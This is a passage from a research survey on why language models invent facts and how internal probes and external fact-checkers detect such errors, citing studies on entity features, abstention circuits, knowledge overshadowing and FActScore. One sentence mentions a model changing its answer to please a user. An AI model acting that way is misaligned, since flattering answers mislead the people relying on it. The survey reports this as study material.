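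Lu and colleagues checked this with six sets of controls for how concentrated the true answers are. Linearity remained a significant predictor of hallucination with five of them. The sixth controlled for the effective number of answers, a count that gives little weight to rare ones. With it, the association stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). A regression on that control and the identity of the model explained 61% of the variation in hallucination rates, and adding linearity raised this only to 65%.

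The two explanations can both be partly true. To separate them, researchers would have to change the hidden state predicted by the map while the model is answering, then see whether the answer changes to match. Lu and colleagues did not do this. They also fitted their maps only to real subjects and did not check whether the maps predict the particular answers models give for made-up ones. A relation's linearity is therefore a fairly good warning sign of fabrication, but its role as a cause is still conjecture.

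### Unfamiliar names

The ease with which a model produces a candidate answer does not explain why the model states it. Lu and colleagues found that the same four models could withhold such answers when given different instructions. The table shows the average share of SyntHal questions that each model answered with an invented fact.

| Model | Correlation with linearity | Told to answer in a short phrase | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" if it does not know |
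|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 64% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 21% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 48% | 27% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 87% | 27% | 0% |

The correlations come from the short-phrase condition. Qwen invented an answer 87% of the time under the short-phrase instruction and never under the "I don't know" instruction. SyntHal contains only made-up subjects, so these figures don't measure how many real facts the models would have withheld under the "I don't know" instruction. But the drop is hard to explain unless the models can readily abstain when prompted to.

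Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found an internal signal that could support this. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got everything wrong.

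Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four entity types. For example, a known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", while an unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model, which means adding a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs. They asked the smaller, 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the unknown-entity feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of them. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write that feature, it refused much less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about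 a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when they added the known-entity feature. The vectors added in steering were about twice the size of the hidden state, so the model was working well outside its normal range.

The features also affect how the model recalls facts. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity feature, the heads that extract attributes attended less to the entity's name, even when the model knew the entity well. Adding the known-entity feature had the opposite effect. They found both features using tools trained on the base model, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have reused a distinction that the model had already learned from predicting text.

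### Refusal as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit, meaning a group of connected features, is active by default for any question and leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When the question concerns something familiar, such as Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this circuit and the model answers. The made-up name Michael Batkin does not activate the feature, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

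A hallucination can occur if the feature activates for a name that the model recognises but has no other information about. Recognition switches off the refusal, and the model fills in a plausible answer. Half-familiar subjects are riskier than wholly unknown ones because the feature responds to a familiar name even when the model lacks the requested fact. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

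This account fits Claude 3.5 Haiku better than some smaller models, which show little sign of refusing by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two thirds of those wrong. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named someone other than the winner, Rod Steiger. Nearly all the questions about later events mentioned a year, so the model seems to have reacted to signs of recency rather than gaps in its knowledge.

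Asking a model whether it knows something does not reliably avoid the problem. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) found that models' reports of their own knowledge reflected how well text in general tends to cover an entity, not what the particular model had retained.

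### Why the signal to abstain often loses

If a model contains a signal that a question is unanswerable but answers anyway, something must prevent that signal from deciding the reply. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this mechanism in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used three collections of questions: questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a needed document removed. These differ from questions about made-up entities, but in both cases the model should decline to answer.

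They measured each model's inclination just before it wrote anything. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Nguyen and colleagues listed the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", and treated all others as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is

Δ(x) = (highest logit among answering tokens) − (highest logit among abstaining tokens)

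A margin of zero or more favours answering. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so the top answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the top abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

The margin reflected whether a question was answerable, with an average AUROC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation). But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

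Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the margin is approximately a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLPs. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of these components and searched for the ones that mattered to the decision. They found a small set, typically about 5% of the components, which they call the commit-abstain circuit. Components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. Through about the first 80% of the layers, the contributions favoured answering whether or not the model eventually abstained. The contributions towards abstaining came later and were often too small to reverse the total.

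Nguyen and colleagues then amplified each group of components. Moderately amplifying the abstaining group reduced wrongful answers from 30% to 20%, but needless abstentions rose from 32% to 42%. Even amplifying this group a thousandfold did not eliminate wrongful answers, while amplifying the answering group tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions.

Removing the answering components mostly turned abstentions into answers. If the two groups of components simply opposed each other, removing this one should have made the models abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that the answering components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

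### Using the signal

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to decide whether to answer or abstain, based on the separate contributions of the circuit's components. It decided correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% using the sign of the margin. Needless abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. A network given the same number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin.

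The 12.2-point gain shows that the hidden states contain more information about answerability than the models use. It is weaker evidence that this information is found only in the circuit, because an existing detector that reads whole hidden states reached about 79% on the same test. The gain was measured on new questions from the three collections used for training. On two collections not used for training, the average gain was 6.9 points.

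Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these hallucinations are failures of control rather than knowledge. That seems right for the questions they used, where the model has evidence that it should abstain but answers anyway. They leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, for which the model may have no such evidence.

Making a reply open like a refusal also isn't enough to make the model refuse. Kazei pushed the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal just before the first word. Almost every reply then opened like a refusal, but only about a third ended as one, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state gave the same proportion. A push in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. So the direction Kazei found controls how the reply starts, and the model's facts are stored elsewhere.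 Gemma 2 2B's replies ended as refusals more often, in 87% of cases after a strong push and 30 to 40% after a weaker one.

### Relations stated in the prompt

The relations discussed so far come from the model's weights. A model can also pick up new relations from its prompt, and it seems to hold these differently. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 models short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relations that the prompt only implied. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could generally work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother. They did equally well when random three-letter strings replaced the names. A model can therefore reason about a relation without knowing anything about the entities, even if they don't exist.

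To find out how the models stored the family, Qin and colleagues used a second prompt in which Daisy had a daughter, Eve, and Eve had a daughter, Fiona. They replaced the hidden state at the first "Beth" in the original prompt with the one at "Eve". If a model attached the label "has mother Daisy" to Eve, it should have named Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead it treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, as Beth had been, so the model must hold the family structure separately from the names.

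The two parts combine by simple addition:

hidden state at a name ≈ (part for the name) + (part for the role)

Qin and colleagues confirmed this by taking the hidden states for the same name in two roles and subtracting one from the other, which leaves only the difference between the roles. When they added this difference to one person's hidden state in a new family and subtracted it from another's, the model answered as if the two had swapped roles. The models mostly stored single links, such as mother to daughter, and combined them only when a question required it. The exceptions were especially common with family trees.

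Answering "Who is Beth's mother?" takes two lookups in the memory that attention reads from. The model first goes from the name Beth to her role, and later from the mother's role to a name. The two directions use separate entries, so Qin and colleagues could edit one without changing the other. They replaced the name stored for Alice's role with Daisy. The models then gave contradictory answers, still identifying Beth as Alice's daughter but naming Daisy as Beth's mother.

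These false memories show that a model can state a relation in one direction and deny it in the other without anything in its computation correcting the mismatch, so a person who checks one answer learns little about the other. The memories came from deliberate editing, so they don't show how often models contradict themselves in normal use.

### How far this applies to the largest models

These experiments require access to a model's internal computations, and outsiders generally can't access those of the largest commercial systems. Most of the evidence about refusal and abstention comes from models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues extended their work to Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B. They identified a circuit in both, and their trained policy improved decisions on unfamiliar questions by 6.3 points on average. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published,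 is the only commercial model among those examined.

The effects can weaken as models grow. Steering with entity features worked less well in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 than in the 2-billion-parameter one. Linearity and hallucination were still correlated (0.58) in Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model, which answered 68% of the questions about made-up subjects, compared with 48% for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The two Mistral models differ in training as well as size, but the comparison gives no reason to expect that size alone makes a model abstain.

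Li and Shi tested 36 models at or near the frontier from the outside, asking each about thousands of real people, tools and papers, and some fictional ones. They told the models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise a name. The models almost never got credit for recognising a fictional person, but "unknown" and an invented biography both score zero, so the scores cannot show how often the models made something up. They do show that many real people are nearly unknown even to these models. On average, only about one model in eight could state a specific fact about an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist.

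The general mechanism, in which signs of unfamiliarity compete with a tendency to answer, has appeared in several model families and in a commercial system, so larger models probably have some version of it. The rates are much less likely to carry over to larger models. The share of unanswerable questions on which the margin favoured answering varied almost fourfold even among Nguyen and colleagues' ten models, and developers may have trained newer models specifically to abstain.

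## Why do models link well-known things wrongly, and do their internal states reveal it?

Some fabricated relations link well-known things. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". Obama and Chicago are both famous, and many texts mention them together because he lived, taught law and began his political career there, but he was born in Honolulu. A model that writes "Chicago" has learned about both entities and their association, but it states the wrong relation between them.

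People also link well-known things wrongly. Cheang and colleagues contrast their example with a sentence they present as true, that Obama studied in Chicago, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

An unfamiliar name can trigger a refusal, but a well-known one like "Barack Obama" typically doesn't, even when the model links it to the wrong thing. It is therefore important to know how training produces these wrong links and whether the model's internal states distinguish them from correct ones.

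### Learning that two names go together

A model can often predict the next word just by learning which words tend to appear together. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) cites models that gave Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does.

To separate this habit from knowledge of a fact, they invented 20 pairs of facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for its lions. One set of texts stated each fact outright in ten phrasings, and another conveyed it through a temporary clue. With real names, a text of the second kind would say that London is colored red, Paris green and Rome blue, and that the capital of France is colored green. Paris appears with France no more often than London or Rome does, so counting which words appear together does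 not help identify the capital.

After fine-tuning models on one set or the other, they compared probabilities in two ways:

comparison ratio = p(Paris | "The capital city of France is") / p(London | "The capital city of France is")

negation ratio = p(Paris | "The capital city of France is") / p(Paris | "The capital city of France is not")

A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both. If it has learned only that the names go together, the comparison ratio will be high but the negation ratio will be close to 1, because the word "not" makes no difference to which names go together. Models trained on the plain statements showed this second pattern. They also did badly on anything beyond a direct question, as these scores for Llama 3 8B show:

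| Task | Trained on plain statements | Trained on indirect clues |
|---|---|---|
| Name the animal that a city is famous for | 100% | 100% |
| Pick that animal from a list | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Name the city famous for a given animal | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Say which of two cities' animals is faster, and similar | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Name the animal that a country's capital is famous for | 38.8% | 92.5% |

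A 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the plain statements did no better, scoring 42.5% on the list questions and 35.0% on the last task, although Zhang, Li and Wu trained it with a lighter method.

They then undid the training changes one layer at a time. After training on plain statements, the direct answers depended mostly on changes in the middle layers. Performance on the list questions depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever texts the model had learned from. The model thus seems to store the association between names largely apart from the fact itself.

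The experiment covers a few new facts and a short period of training. In pretraining, a model sees famous facts in many contexts and probably learns much more about Obama than which words surround his name. But a model can score 100% on direct questions, as in this experiment, and still have learned little more than an association.

### When a common fact crowds out a rarer one

Co-occurrence becomes a problem when a question contains a detail that should change the answer. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Yuji Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked the open model Olmo for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. "AI scientist" had outweighed "female", an effect the group calls overshadowing.

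The same group looked for a numerical rule in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. Each data set had a common pattern and a rare one, which shared most of their tokens but led to different answers. The group varied three quantities:

- P, relative popularity, is the number of examples of the common pattern divided by the number of the rare one. It ran from 2 to 100.
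- L, relative length, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that sets the rare pattern apart. It ran from 1 to 100.
- S is the size of the model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

They measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, and divided this by how often it gave that answer where it was correct. This relative hallucination rate, R, rose with the logarithm of each quantity:

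R(P) = α log(P/P_c), R(L) = β log(L/L_c), R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The Greek letters and the terms with a subscript c are constants fitted to the data. The formulas predict that every tenfold increase in P, L or S adds the same number of percentage points to R.

The group's 2024 figures allow a rough check for popularity. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on made-up events and their locations, had a rate of 51.2% at a ratio of 10 to 1 and 74.4% at 100 to 1. A straight line between these two points, with the ratio on a logarithmic scale, gives 60.4% at 25 to 1 and 67.4% at 50 to 1, compared with measured rates of 59.4% and 67.8%. For the dates of events, the same calculation gives rates 4 to 5 points too high. The line must fail at higher ratios, because for locations it would pass 100% at about 1,300 to 1.

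In 2025 the group fitted the law to the models trained on random tokens and used it to predict R for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate on average, or about 4 percentage points when the rate is 50%. They were accurate, but the group had planted the facts at known ratios. Nobody can yet count how often a real corpus supports each possible answer to a question, so the law cannot predict how likely a model is to give Chicago as Obama's birthplace.

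The evidence on model size is less clear. In the 2024 experiments, Llama 2 7B had a much higher rate than the 410-million-parameter Pythia on event dates (70.5% against 26.3% at 100 to 1), but these models differ in more than size. Within the Pythia family, the average rate on random sequences rose only from 77.3% at 160 million parameters to 82.1% at 2.8 billion. The larger models did not have lower rates in these comparisons, but size alone may not raise the rate much.

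OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o shows the effect of length. It gave a 0% chance that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box would be alive when the box opened. When the question described the rest of the apparatus at length, it answered 50%, the familiar answer for a cat that was alive at the start. Similarly, in the sentence about Obama, the single word "born" must outweigh everything that ties him to Chicago.

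Some of these errors can be corrected because the overshadowed word is still in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compute the next-token probabilities twice, once with the full prompt and once with the overshadowed word hidden, and subtract the second set of log probabilities from the first. This favors answers that depend on the overshadowed word. On their synthetic test, the share of Mistral 7B's answers that were correct rose from 21.6% to 49.5%.

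### Detectors that use the model's own signals

A model may show no sign of uncertainty when a strong association leads it to make an error. Detectors that examine only the model can therefore struggle to catch these errors, and most such detectors use one of four signals.

The cheapest is token probability, which the model computes anyway. A detector can flag answers with a low average or a very low minimum.

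Another is agreement among repeated answers. The software asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks whether the answers match. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing, so that "Honolulu" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" count as agreement. If p_c is the share of answers with meaning c,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Ten answers that all mean Honolulu give H = 0. Five for Chicago, three for Honolulu and two for New York give H = 1.03 (with natural logarithms), which suggests that the model is guessing. The drawback is that the model must generate many answers.

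A detector can also use stated confidence, by asking the model for a number or asking it whether its own answer is true.

The fourth signal is the hidden state, which a detector reads with a probe. In its usual form, a probe computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to answers they have already marked as right or wrong. A probe costs almost nothing to run, but it requires access to the model's internals and a supply of marked answers.

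Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75.

### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

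Cheang and colleagues tested whether these signals work equally well on errors that arise in different ways. They took 12,293 queries from Wikidata about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answered them by completing sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Llama completed 3,506 correctly and 8,787 wrongly.

Cheang and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. They blocked attention to the name, which a model normally needs to recall a fact, and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token shifted. They measured the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ, and used the average shift for correct answers as the threshold. They classed wrong answers with a larger shift as associated hallucinations, meaning that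 the model drew them from something it had learned about the person, and those with a smaller shift as unassociated. Llama produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations.

Associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers inside the model. At layer 25, the hidden states at the end of the prompt varied widely from person to person for both (average cosine similarity of about 0.2), while those for unassociated hallucinations were more alike (about 0.5). Some of the resemblance between associated hallucinations and correct answers comes from the sorting, which selects wrong answers that rely on the name as heavily as correct ones do. But the resemblance also appeared when Cheang and colleagues corrupted the hidden states directly, and that test was not used in the sorting.

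They then trained or applied each detector on correct answers mixed with one type of error. The AUROCs for Llama were:

| Signal | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

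Every signal worked well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. In a separate test, agreement among five repeated answers scored 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones. Mistral showed the same gap, with the probe on the last token scoring 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones.

The detector in the page views row uses only the person's fame and ignores the answer, yet it comes within 0.06 of the best probe on unassociated errors. A probe that appears to detect false answers may therefore get much of its score from detecting obscure people.

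The type of error also varies with the subject's popularity. In the least-viewed third, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. In the most-viewed third, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so nearly three in ten errors about well-known people were associated hallucinations, the type that detectors miss. People probably ask about famous subjects more often than those subjects appear in a random sample from Wikidata, so associated hallucinations probably make up a larger share of errors in practice than the 16% found for Llama.

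Refusal training had the same limit. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It declined only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. When the model was trained on associated errors instead, the refusal rate for them rose to just 33%.

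The two types differ in degree, since some correct answers also fall below the threshold. Blocking attention shows only that an answer depends on the name, not which association produced it or where in the training text that association came from. Establishing that requires planting the association in the training text.

### Planting a misleading clue

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used 20,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They tied surnames to attributes, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ, a person had the attribute value assigned to their surname. Otherwise, the value was chosen at random from all possible values. At ρ = 0.9, a surname usually predicts the attribute correctly but is sometimes wrong.

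The models learned about 10,000 of these people, each described in 50 ways, and Wang and colleagues kept the rest for testing. They tried detectors based on token probabilities, attention and probes. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but all got worse as ρ rose, and most failed at 0.9. The same happened when they taught the invented people to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

They also trained models to say "I don't know" about people they had never encountered. As ρ rose, the models did this less often and recalled fewer facts about the people they had been trained on. Models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters showed the same decline.

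The drop in refusals is only partly a failure. When ρ is 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right about nine times in ten for the attribute tied to that surname, and some users would prefer that guess to a refusal. The loss of recall is harder to excuse, because the models had been given the correct facts.

Real training text has no ρ to read off, so for existing models Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in. They put SimpleQA's short factual questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, running each question ten times and taking the most common answer. They then measured how often the entities in the question and in the answer appeared in the same articles:

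J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

If one name appears in 100 articles, the other in 60, and both in 40, J is 40/120, or 0.33. As J rose, the models stated higher confidence and gave more consistent answers, even when they were wrong. For the two open models whose internals were accessible, every detector got worse as J rose, and most were barely better than chance in the fifth of cases with the highest J. This is a correlation, and entities that share many articles may also differ from others in other ways. But the result agrees with the experiment in which Wang and colleagues controlled the cause.

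Their theoretical result explains why confidence doesn't reveal these errors. Imagine that every fact is a point on a sphere with the label +1 or −1. In one region 99% of the labels are +1, in another 99% are −1, and elsewhere the labels are random. A model that has learned this overall pattern will output about 0.98 for a new point in the first region (0.99 − 0.01), about −0.98 in the second, and about 0 in the rest. A detector that flags weak outputs will catch guesses in the random region. It will pass every guess in the other two, even about facts the model has never seen, because the region alone makes the output strong.

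A model that only memorized its examples would be easy to check, since it would output nearly 0 for anything new, but it would have learned no patterns. Wang and colleagues prove this for kernel regression, a simpler method that matches very wide neural networks under certain conditions, not for language models as developers train them. In their setting, the confident guesses are right 99% of the time, so the confidence is not unreasonable, but the exceptions look exactly like the cases that follow the pattern.

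### Evidence that errors are readable

Other researchers report probes that detect hallucinations very well. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.952 for a simple probe on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the signal lay along one direction, the difference between the average hidden state for false answers and the average for true ones. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance (0.499). *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 for probes on similar models, and at most 0.541 for detectors based on repeated sampling.

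Most of these scores come from tests in which the model reads prepared pairs of true and false answers instead of writing its own. Such answers can differ in style as well as truth. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) scored answers by comparing their wording alone, without access to any model, and reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Lee and colleagues and Aiersilan used some datasets from the same family as HaluEval, and both also used TruthfulQA. Wording alone gave 0.69 on TruthfulQA, so it explains less there. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to paired examples.

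Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tested 22 detectors on answers that models had written freely. On the HaluBench collection, two probes trained on marked answers scored about 0.91 for Llama 3.3 70B, while the methods that needed no marked answers stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, a collection of human-marked answers based on supplied documents, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Probes can evidently work on a model's own answers, but success on one collection doesn't reliably predict success on another.

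The hidden state may also add little to what the model's output scores already show. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. The gap was usually smaller for invalid conclusions, although "yes" always scored higher. By moving the cut-off, Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without the probe. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the raw scores was only 0.008.

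Results are similar for factual questions in ordinary use. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the probability a model assigned to its answer detected errors better than a probe did in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters.

Neither result settles the Obama case, in which the model's output is confident. Confident errors like this are common. According to *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of the hallucinations that models produced despite knowing the right answer were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), found such errors in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

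The best evidence that probes can detect confident errors comes from financial documents. In *Confidently Wrong*, Richard Zhe Wang (2026) gave extracts from company filings to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and asked for figures such as a percentage change. He sampled eight further answers to each question and counted the original answer as confident if all eight agreed with it. On the FinQA test, 15 to 23% of these confident answers were wrong. Probes detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best signal from the models' output.

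That advantage has some practical value. If staff could review only a fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers, selecting them with the probe would include 45% of its errors. Selecting them by the model's own judgment of whether its answers were true would include 37%, and selecting at random would include 20%.

However, the score should be compared with a stricter baseline than 0.5, because in a pilot, a probe on a copy of the model with random weights reached 0.625 by picking up surface features of the text. The probes' scores also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 on a second set of financial questions. And these errors were often mistakes in calculation, in which the model read the right numbers but applied the wrong operation, whereas giving a false birthplace involves no calculation.

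### Recall, confidence or truth?

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples. If most of the wrong answers concern obscure people, it can separate them by familiarity, and if they come from a different writer than the right answers, it can use style. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the probe detects truth, and researchers have to test it on examples where familiarity and style don't predict which answers are correct.

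Negation is one such test. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, so in almost every pair of a true and a false statement, the probes scored the false one higher. This would happen if the early layers represented only whether a city and a country belong together, as Paris and France do but Paris and Australia don't. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well, so the hidden state there carries information about whether a simple statement is true, beyond whether the names fit together.

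*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that this information is fairly general in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, also worked on others, such as logic or events in fiction, but they scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to please a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on every one. However, pushing the hidden state along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, so the model may not use that direction to decide what to write.

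Both studies mainly have the model read statements already known to be true or false. Judging a sentence is a different task from completing one. A model might register "Obama was born in Chicago" as false when it reads the sentence, and still write "Chicago" when completing "Obama was born in" because its association between Obama and Chicago determines the next word.

A model's confidence is also separate from its accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right. It also describes a study by Miao and Ungar in which the direction that a probe uses to read accuracy was almost at right angles to the direction behind stated confidence. Stated confidence can therefore be a poor guide to what a probe would find. On forecasting questions,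 *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that answers stated with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, while a probe's estimates matched the actual success rate much more closely. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model was, on average, almost equally confident in its correct and hallucinated answers.

Commitment to an answer also influences what a probe reads. In the dialogues that *Not One Belief* examined, a probe's reading on Qwen2.5-7B moved with whichever answer the model kept.

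For false links between well-known entities, the evidence suggests that probes mainly detect recall and detect correctness only weakly. Cheang and colleagues' best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, while the probability of the answer was uninformative at 0.49. The hidden state therefore differed in some way between true and false answers that were equally probable. It is unclear how much of that difference reflects truth, because they did not compare their results with an untrained model, and in the financial study such a model came within 0.07 of their probe's score.

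Better probes could improve on this when the model has learned the right fact but another fact overshadows it, because the right fact is still there to find. They can do much less when the model has learned only the wrong association. If a model learned in training that Toronto is the capital of Canada, even a probe that perfectly detected what the model treats as true would mark that answer as correct.

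## How can a stated relation be checked against the world?

Detectors that use a model's own signals can at best show what the model treats as true. Finding out whether a stated relation is true requires comparing it with evidence from outside the model. Most programs that do this split a text into single claims, identify the entities, fetch evidence and judge each claim.

### One biography, step by step

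Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, gave Llama 2 13B passages from Wikipedia and asked it for a biography of Dick Hanley. Cut down to three facts, the result reads: Dick Hanley was a swimmer who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A check of this sentence goes as follows:

1. Splitting it gives three triples: (Dick Hanley, occupation, swimmer), (Dick Hanley, born in, 1936) and (Dick Hanley, died in, 1970).
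2. The name matches two people with Wikipedia pages, a swimmer and a man known for American football.
3. The swimmer's page confirms the birth in 1936. The other man's page gives a death on December 16, 1970.
4. If any page may support any claim, all three claims pass and the sentence scores 100%. If all the claims must fit one person, the swimmer's page supports only two of the three, and the score is 67%.

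The link between the swimmer and the death in 1970 is false. Checking only the names would miss this, because the name is real and each date belongs to someone called Dick Hanley.

Chiang and Lee's remedy is to group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, find the page that best fits the group, and use only that page as evidence. In tests on names that several people share, this lowered scores for two open models' biographies by 8 to 16%. One biography of the explorer John Hemming mixed in facts about two namesakes, and its score fell from 100% to 71%.

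Identifying the entity also helps a checker confirm true claims. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a database of 38.4 million triples drawn entirely from OpenAI's models, with GPT-5.1 supplying the facts. The database contains 309 different entities named "Faculty of Law". A model with web search judged a sample of 1,000 triples and marked 92.8% true and 0.5% false when it also saw a short description of each subject. Without the descriptions, it marked 80.0% true and 7.7% false.

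### What splitting can lose

The best-known claim-by-claim method comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. It breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and computes

score = (claims that the source supports) / (all claims)

Claims were checked individually rather than by sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average, and having people check each biography cost $4.

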